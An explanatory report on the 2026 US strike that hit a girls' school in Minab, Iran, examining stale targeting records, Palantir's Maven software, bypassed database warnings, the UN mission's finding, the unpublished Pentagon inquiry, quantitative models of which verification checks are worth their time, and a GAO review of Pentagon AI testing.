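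Palantir rejects the criticism. A spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company is not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting weaknesses in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault in the strike. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts partly agreed. They said that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the information that goes into Maven, but that users often come to understand such tools in ways that differ from the contract.

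Both accounts can be true, because Maven may have done everything the contract required while the officers using it believed it did more. Some former senior officers who now work for Palantir were in a position to correct them, since they have high-level clearances and keep the software running inside Central Command's headquarters in Tampa. It is unknown whether anyone asked them what Maven checked.

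It is also unclear from the public accounts whether Maven, which took in information about the same sites, displayed the databases' warnings about old records. If it did not, users saw a site's location and function without the warning that should have made them doubt the record, and the fault would lie partly in how the Pentagon and Palantir had joined the systems. If Maven did display the warnings, people ignored them, and the complaint that the software failed to flag stale records would be largely unfounded. Senior commanders may also have known about the warnings in general terms while the staff preparing the list never saw them.

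No public account identifies an AI model that examined a picture of the school, summarised its file or ranked it as a target. Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven at the time, but nothing published connects Claude with this site. SAN reports that Democratic senators asked Hegseth in April whether officials had used AI to develop the target. The Pentagon has not answered publicly.

The people making these claims also have interests. The officials who spoke about overreliance on AI had direct knowledge of the investigation, so there is good reason to take them seriously. But they work for the department that made the mistake, and some may prefer an explanation that involves a contractor's product. Palantir has a large business to protect. The company has since added a tool to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the matter. An automated check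 was evidently possible, but adding one later does not prove that Palantir had a duty to provide it before the war.

Supporters of military AI could argue that the Pentagon had connected its systems enough to build a target list quickly but not enough to bring up an old doubt about one of the entries. The analyst's 2019 note was in a system that was not connected to the target database, and Maven is meant to bring separate sources together. If Maven had included the note and shown it beside the site's record, a planner could have read it in seconds.

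### Which missed check could have stopped it

The table considers the missed checks one at a time. Its answers are inferences from the public accounts.

| Missed check | Would more time have helped? | Would better data have helped? | Would a different tool have helped? | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine review of the record | Not in 2026; staff had already had nine years | Yes, a corrected record would probably have kept the school off the list | Probably, if it compared old and new pictures | When anyone last reviewed the record |
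| Use of the 2019 note | Possibly, if staff had searched other systems | Yes, if the note had reached the database | Probably, if it had linked the two systems | What the note said |
| Response to the database warnings | Probably, if staff had used it to look at a recent picture | Only partly, since the warnings were already right | Possibly, if it had blocked approval until someone cleared the warning | How many records had warnings, and who saw them |
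| Building the list in Maven | Doubtful, since the false description fitted the objectives | Yes | Possibly, if it had flagged old records | What Maven displayed, and what its AI did |
| Civilian harm review | Possibly, with a team to use it | Possibly, with a current map of schools | Less than more staff would have | Whether reviewers would have questioned the site |
| Legal review and final approval | Doubtful, while the file described a military site | Yes | Possibly, if it had shown a recent picture | What the lawyers and commanders saw |

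A force can't count on having better data, even though that looks like the answer almost everywhere in the table. If each of 1,000 records independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is 63 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A military that plans to strike 1,000 fixed sites in a day should expect mistakes in the list even if it maintains its database very well, and it needs somebody to look at the actual sites.

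The best chance to prevent the strike was probably in the response to the warnings. A warning that the Minab record was old would have identified the right problem before the decision. A recent picture of the site existed, and an analyst might have needed only minutes to notice the playground. This judgment depends on CNN's unnamed sources being right that warnings applied to the school's record and that commanders chose to bypass them. If the Pentagon's report shows that nobody with authority over the strike saw a warning, the years of neglect and the way the systems were connected would look more important as causes.

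Either more time or a different tool could have worked by getting someone to look at the recent picture. Without that check, a slower schedule would only have delayed the strike by a few days, and a better interface would not have prevented it if users could click past the warning.

### The UN mission's finding

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran published its report on 17 September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact", and rejected the idea that a missile had missed the base and hit the school.

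The mission did not conclude that the planners knew the building they aimed at was a school. It faulted the United States for failing to update its targeting databases and for failing to do everything feasible to verify that the building was a military objective, as the law of armed conflict requires. Citing civil society organisations, it said the most likely explanation for the strike was failures in verification, including the use of outdated intelligence, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*.

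The mission wrote that the United States had acted "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as quoted in The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. This is recklessness, or knowingly taking a serious risk, which is more serious than negligence, or failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed. Kumar had argued in April that the attack might be criminal if it resulted from recklessness, even if nobody meant to hit a school.

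The difference depends on what people knew, which is also the main uncertainty about the warnings. If commanders saw that the record for Minab was years out of date and approved the strike to save time, the mission's finding has strong support. If the warnings were lost between systems, it is harder to say that any particular person was aware of the risk. The mission worked from interviews, satellite images, videos, weapons analysis and official Iranian statements. According to Shalev, it wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, so it assessed the American decision from outside. The mission's standard, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than the standard of proof in a criminal trial. The mission is not a court, but prosecutors can use its findings.

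### The US position and the unpublished report

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. Trump at first blamed Iran and claimed that it too had Tomahawks. Weapons experts told CNN that it does not. In June he said that nobody had attacked the school on purpose. In July he acknowledged that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but said he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, came closest to an official admission on 19 May, when he told Congress that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the impact with an American strike. The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report. A White House spokeswoman responded that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

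Some people inside the Pentagon recognised within hours that the United States was responsible, according to officials involved in the investigation. The first two stages of the standard damage assessment pointed to the same conclusion within a week. In the usual third stage, analysts, normally from the DIA, examine all the relevant images and intelligence. As of early July, nobody had ordered this stage, three sources told Cohen. One of them said Central Command had "locked down" the investigation. A US official said the third stage hadn't been ordered because an independent inquiry was meant to replace it.

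A general from outside Central Command led that inquiry and submitted a first version of the report in April, according to members of Congress. Central Command then kept it for further examination. The delay matters because interviews with the people involved in the strike could help commanders avoid another one. CNN's sources said only a handful of officers had access to those interviews while US forces were still attacking Iran.

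In October 2026 the Pentagon planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It had not made a final decision on the date. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. That deadline would have little force while the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing, as it did again that month. The Senate's draft also seeks the report's release.

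The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and plan to investigate the Pentagon's conduct of the war, according to The Times of Israel's *Democrats set sights on Hegseth as Iran war fuels post-election pressure*. The Pentagon had still not released its conclusions when ABC Color reported from Minab on 27 November. That week, a Tehran court held its first hearing in a civil case in which relatives of the dead seek compensation from the United States.

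## Checks and the time they take

An analyst with a recent satellite picture might have needed only minutes to notice the playground in Minab. Other checks take hours or days, and each catches some mistakes but misses others. A force that wants to be both fast and accurate has to decide which checks to run on which targets, within legal limits.

### The legal duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but this duty is also part of customary law, which binds all states, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*.

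Which checks are feasible depends on the time available, the resources and the conditions of the operation. A ship's crew under missile attack may have a minute and one radar picture, while planners preparing to strike a fixed site may have years of satellite images. The same duty to check therefore demands far more of the planners. Just Security argues that using years-old data is hard to reconcile with this duty when commercial satellite images show that a target building's use has changed.

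Commanders partly control how much time they have, so the duty would mean little if they could set a short deadline and then plead a lack of time. Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians throughout planning and execution, so the law covers the weeks in which staff could have checked the Minab record. A government could reply that it could not wait because it needed surprise, which is a reasonable defence for skipping a check that takes a day but a weak one if the check takes five minutes.

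Under another article of the protocol, attackers must presume that a school or similar building is not in military use if there is doubt. This presumption only helps if somebody has doubts, and a file that describes the building as a naval facility gives its readers no reason to doubt. US practice also accepts an attack made in the reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was lawful. The legal question in a case like Minab is therefore largely whether it was reasonable to rely on the file without checking it.

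### The checks in US doctrine

Joint Publication 3-60, the main US manual on targeting, divides the work into six phases. The commander sets objectives, staff develop and prioritise targets, and staff work out which weapons suit each one. The commander then decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the missions, and staff assess the results. Staff do most of the checks on what a target is during target development, the phase in which the Minab process probably failed, according to Just Security. Just Security also reports that the manual requires current data and a review of intelligence from all sources, so staff should not simply accept a label inherited from a database.

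US doctrine distinguishes deliberate targeting, which staff plan in advance, from dynamic targeting, which is used for targets that appear too late for the normal plan. In dynamic targeting, staff can have only minutes to do the same checks.

Public accounts rarely include the time a single check takes. The times below are rough estimates for trained staff who already have the file open.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Rough time |
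|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last review | Neglected records | Recent records that are wrong | Seconds |
| New picture | Changes visible from above | A new use behind the same walls | Minutes if a picture exists, otherwise hours or days |
| Second analyst working blind | Slips and hasty first impressions | Anything in the picture that would mislead both analysts | As long as the first analysis |
| Independent source | Faults in one sensor or informant | Errors with a common cause | Minutes to days |
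| Tracing a claim to its original report | Lost qualifiers, repeated reports, invented facts | A false original | Minutes to days |
| Search for contrary evidence | Facts that nobody looked for | Facts that nobody recorded | Minutes to hours |
| Legal review | Attacks that would be unlawful on the facts in the file | False facts in the file | Minutes to hours |
| Civilian harm review | Schools, clinics and homes near the target | People whom no map or picture shows | Under an hour to days |

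### Dates and new pictures

Software can check the date of every record in a database almost instantly. But a recent date shows only that somebody opened the record and marked it as reviewed, not how carefully they checked it.

*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites a CNN report that analysts had updated Iran's mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed ones largely unverified. That order makes sense in the last days before a war, because information about moving targets goes out of date fastest, but it means staff have to review the fixed sites earlier, in peacetime. In a Reuters investigation carried by TimesLIVE as *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years long online presence* (2026), Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer at CSIS, drew a similar lesson from the school strike and called for closer periodic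 reviews of target lists.

Regular reviews need not take many analysts. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in satellite imagery at Middlebury College, said there are thousands of targets across Iran, according to NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026). If there were 5,000, reviewing each one twice a year would mean 40 reviews per working day. Two analysts could do that if each review took 20 minutes, or ten if each took two hours. The actual workload would be larger, because the United States also keeps records on other countries and some sites need more than a picture.

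Even then, some records would be wrong. If buildings change their use once every ten years on average, as in the earlier model, about 120 of the 5,000 records would be out of date on any given day. A new picture taken shortly before the strike can catch many of these. If a force rechecks every fixed target 24 to 48 hours ahead, the chance that a building changes its use between the recheck and the strike is at most about 1 in 1,800 in this model. The same recheck would be useless for a mobile launcher, which would have left long before the strike.

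The number of people in a building changes much faster than its use. A school can be empty at midnight and full at ten the next morning, so a day-old picture is poor evidence of how many people will be inside. Staff also need to know the school's hours or look again just before firing.

The Minab compound shows why staff need to repeat the check. A clinic there got its own wall between 2022 and 2023, years after the school did, according to NPR. The February attack hit both. An analyst who updated the file in 2020 could have correctly removed the school and left the future clinic on the list.

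### A second analyst and a second source

A second analyst works blind if they see the picture but not the software's label or the first analyst's conclusion. The wording of the question can also affect their answer, since an analyst asked "What is in this yard?" is more likely to consider a drilling truck than one asked "Is this a missile launcher?"

A second, blind analysis takes as long as the first, but it doesn't have to delay the decision by that much. Neither analyst needs the other's result, so they can work at the same time, which mostly requires extra staff. If they disagree, a supervisor can look for new evidence that would settle the question. Their agreement is weaker evidence if the picture they both used is misleading.

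A different kind of sensor may reveal what the camera missed. In the earlier example of rare launchers, a detector flagged 45 launchers correctly and 199 other vehicles wrongly. Suppose a radar then examines all 244. Like the camera, it recognises 90 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other vehicles. If the two sensors' errors are independent, about 40 launchers and 4 other vehicles remain flagged, so 91 per cent of flags are right, up from 18 per cent.

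The result is much worse if some vehicles fool both sensors. Long steel tubes on a truck might look like a launcher to a camera and to a radar. Let *s* be the share of the camera's false flags that fool the radar for the same reason. The number of false flags left is

199 × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.02)

| False flags that fool both sensors for the same reason | Launchers left | Other vehicles left | Share of flags that are right |
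|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 40 | 4 | 91% |
| 5% | about 40 | 14 | 75% |
| 10% | about 40 | 23 | 63% |
| 25% | about 40 | 53 | 43% |
| 50% | about 40 | 101 | 29% |

When half the false flags appear on both sensors, most of the vehicles that both have "confirmed" are harmless. Even a 5 per cent overlap more than triples the number of false flags that remain. An analyst who assumed that the sensors' errors were independent would report 91 per cent confidence in every row of the table.

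Requiring both sensors to agree also means missing some launchers. The camera missed 5 of the original 50, and the radar rejected about 5 more. Missing that many may be acceptable before firing but not in a first search.

To judge whether two sources are independent, staff can ask what single fault would make both wrong, such as an error in a shared informant's account, an old database or an AI model. If the sources are sensors, testers can also run both on scenes with known answers and count how often they make the same mistake. A count well above what chance would produce is a warning that the sensors' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

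### Original reports and contrary evidence

Tracing a claim means following it back to the first person or sensor that recorded it. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship did something close to this when they examined the underlying intelligence. Tracing can reveal that ten reports all came from one informant, though it can't show whether that informant told the truth. Tracing takes minutes if the report links to its sources and the reader has clearance to open them. If the source belongs to another agency, staff may have to wait hours or days for an answer.

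To search for contrary evidence, an analyst lists what they would expect to find if the judgment were wrong, then looks for it. If a supposed naval building were really a school, it might have a playground, a website, a name on a local map and children arriving every morning.

In Minab, such a search would have found a school website with photographs of children in class and at play, and a tag in a local business listing. Reuters found both, according to TimesLIVE. The playground was also visible from above.

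The updating rule for odds shows how useful a short search can be. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a building is a school. Suppose also that a search would find a website or listing for 90 per cent of schools, but would wrongly link a school website or listing to only 1 per cent of military buildings. If the search finds something, the chance that the building is a school rises from 5 to 83 per cent. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent. In a region where few schools have websites, finding nothing would lower the chance much less, and an enemy could invent a school online to protect a base.

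The wording of a search also affects what it finds. The Minab school belonged to a network of 59 schools affiliated with the IRGC, according to TimesLIVE, so a search for links between the site and the IRGC could have seemed to confirm the old record. That affiliation alone doesn't make a school a lawful target. A search for signs of a school would have indicated what the site actually was.

### Legal review and civilian harm review

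A military lawyer compares the facts in a target's file with the law. This review catches mistakes such as a plan to attack a building that the file identifies as a clinic. As Just Security points out, it would not have revealed the error in Minab if the lawyer had only the outdated label. The estimate of civilian deaths has the same weakness, because planners who believe a building is an unoccupied military site will expect few deaths.

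The lawyer could also ask when somebody last looked at the site and request the picture. This might add five minutes, and it would test the facts as well as the legal reasoning.

Civilian harm staff also propose less harmful options, so they can reduce deaths even if nobody corrects a misidentified target. The Minab strike came on a Saturday morning, during lessons. A reviewer who knew only that civilians used buildings near the base could have suggested striking the base at night. The school would then probably have been empty, even if it had stayed on the target list. Commanders might have rejected the idea because they wanted to hit the IRGC's navy at the start of the war, but they would have had to consider it.

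The duty of care continues after approval. Just Security reports three missile impacts in Minab and asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first. The Los Angeles Times reports two missiles. A force that fires its missiles some time apart and can watch the site has a last chance to stop, but it may not have that chance if all the missiles are on their way within minutes.

### When to stop checking

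There is always another check that staff could run. A sensible rule is to continue while the harm that the next check can be expected to avert exceeds the cost of the delay:

chance that the target is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × harm of a wrong strike > cost of delay

During a check, a real target may escape or harm people. Suppose an identification has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, whether the target is a mobile launcher or a fixed building, and a 20-minute check would reveal 80 per cent of such mistakes. The expected benefit of the check is then 8 per cent of the harm of a wrong strike for either target.

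A launcher that stays in place for 30 minutes on average has a 49 per cent chance of leaving during the check. For the building, the wait is assumed to reduce the value of the strike by 0.1 per cent, perhaps because someone might move equipment out. Delay reduces the value of a strike only in the 90 per cent of cases in which the target is real.

| | Mobile launcher | Fixed building |
|---|---|---|
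| Value lost in 20 minutes if the target is real | 49% | 0.1% |
| Expected cost of delay, as a share of the value of a correct strike | 44% | 0.09% |
| The check is worthwhile if the harm of a wrong strike exceeds | 5.5 times the value of a correct one | About a hundredth of the value of a correct one |

For the building, almost any risk to civilians justifies the check. For the launcher, whether the check is justified depends on whom the launcher threatens and who might die if it is really a drilling truck. A quick check may be worthwhile when a long one isn't. A two-minute check that reveals 40 per cent of mistakes would lose only about 6 per cent of the launchers, and it would be worthwhile if a wrong strike did at least 1.5 times as much harm as a correct one did good.

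Staff can also lose fewer launchers during a check by having a drone follow any that leave. If the drone loses only one in five of these, staff lose about 10 per cent of all the launchers during the 20-minute check, instead of 49 per cent. The check is then worthwhile if the harm of a wrong strike is at least 1.1 times the value of a correct one.

One time limit for every target would work badly. If every check took 20 minutes, nearly half the launchers would escape, and some might fire at a town or a base. If every check took two minutes, a list of 1,000 buildings with 100 wrong identifications would still contain 60 of them, compared with 20 after the longer check. Those 40 extra wrong identifications would save 300 hours of staff time, which is one 12-hour shift for 25 people.

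The rule is hard to apply because no one can put a precise value on a life or a destroyed launcher, and a team eager to fire may underestimate the harm of being wrong. Commanders would do better to set minimum checks for each type of target before an operation, when they are under less pressure. The rule also covers only whether another check is worth the time. If there is no time to resolve a serious doubt, the force may have to hold its fire.

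### Checks at machine speed

Some checks can run on every target without adding much delay. They are most useful when they rely on evidence that the original error has not affected and when they are hard to switch off.

A hard stop on stale records would prevent approval until someone had attached a recent picture and signed for the review. The warnings in the Iranian records apparently did not block approval, since commanders bypassed them. A stop that relies on dates in the target database would fail where those dates are wrong, and a hurried officer could mark a record as reviewed without looking at it. In the ten-year model, an age limit of five years would let through records with up to a 39 per cent chance of being out of date, while a limit of six months would reduce that maximum to 5 per cent.

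Commanders will want to override the stop in an emergency. The software could let them do this for one target at a time, if they give a written reason and an officer outside the team planning the strike agrees. That would make it harder to clear hundreds of warnings at once and would record who accepted each risk.

For written reports, software can require every sentence to link to the passage that supports it. This exposes statements with no source, but a model can still link a sentence to a real passage that doesn't support it. A second program can compare the sentence with the passage, but if it uses the same model, it may misread the passage in the same way. People still need to open some of the links, which a commander with a printed brief can't do. Experiments suggest that this checking is worth the effort. Volunteers who saw matching paragraphs from a news article caught about twice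 as many wrong answers as those who saw only a model's explanation.

Sampling audits measure how many mistakes get through. Auditors pick approved items at random and check them thoroughly against the original sources. If 1 per cent of the approved items are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake. Checking 300 items at 20 minutes each takes 100 staff hours. The audit can run without delaying any strike, but it may find a mistake only after the attack. It is mainly useful for estimating the error rate used in the rule for checking. The auditors should not report to the commander whose approvals they examine. They also need sources beyond the file, or they will repeat its errors.

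Palantir added an automated check to Maven after the Minab strike. A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that the tool re-examines the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it. The tool is supposed to "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review may have missed" and had already caught some anomalies, the person said. Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

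These are reasonable steps, since software can reread thousands of files faster than people can. But the account of Palantir's tool comes from one unnamed person and includes no count of the mistakes it caught or missed, or of its false alarms. It is also unclear what information the tool uses. The old Minab record was wrong but may have been internally consistent, so a tool that read only that record might have found nothing to flag. A tool that also read the analyst's 2019 note, or compared the record with a recent picture, would have had a much better chance of catching the error.

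The tool could also make people less careful. Suppose reviewers catch half of all wrong records and the tool catches 60 per cent. If their errors are independent, together they catch 80 per cent. If reviewers start to rely on the tool and catch only 20 per cent themselves, the combined figure falls to 68 per cent. That is still more than reviewers caught alone, so the risk of overreliance doesn't justify rejecting the tool, but it does make it important to tell users exactly what the tool checks. Some users reportedly expected Maven to flag stale records before it had this feature. No public account says whether commanders can override its flags.

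### The GAO review of testing and monitoring

A tool that checks other tools also needs testing. *Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US Government Accountability Office on 14 October 2026, describes how the Pentagon organises this work under the name "Responsible AI". The central office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance and policy, which the armed services and defence agencies carry out in their own projects. A small division in the central office was supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, and to remove regulatory barriers to its adoption.

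The Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI contained 64 efforts. As of April 2026, 29 were incomplete, according to Military Times. The working council that coordinates them did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have helped with problems they had during the gap. The council has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet.

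GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. They included the Defense Intelligence Agency, the NGA and Special Operations Command, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports most of the answers in the table.

| Question about the project | Answers |
|---|---|
| Will anyone continuously monitor its output after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 don't know |
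| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do any of its requirements match the Responsible AI principles? | 4 no |

Seven offices planned to monitor their projects, which is better than the public criticism might suggest. But a plan to monitor does not show that anyone will find or fix errors. The four offices that had identified no operational risks may have had harmless tools, or they may not have looked hard enough.

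The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the January 2026 strategy and the war with Iran, though the project summaries were current to March 2026. The ten projects were a small part of the 378 AI uses officials had counted by February 2026, which they thought was probably an undercount. The review relies on documents and officials' answers, so it is better evidence of how the Pentagon organises testing than of how often its tools make mistakes.

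In a written response, the Marine Corps said the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the intelligence work takes place. The Air Force said in another that too little information was available about the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models, according to Bot Mutiny. If testers can't see what data went into two models, they will struggle to judge whether the models make independent errors, and so whether one is a useful check on the other.

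Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR in an article carried by KJZZ that the principles come from a memo and are not a binding departmental instruction. GAO recommended that the Pentagon define the council's role and address the division's staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October. Officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring.
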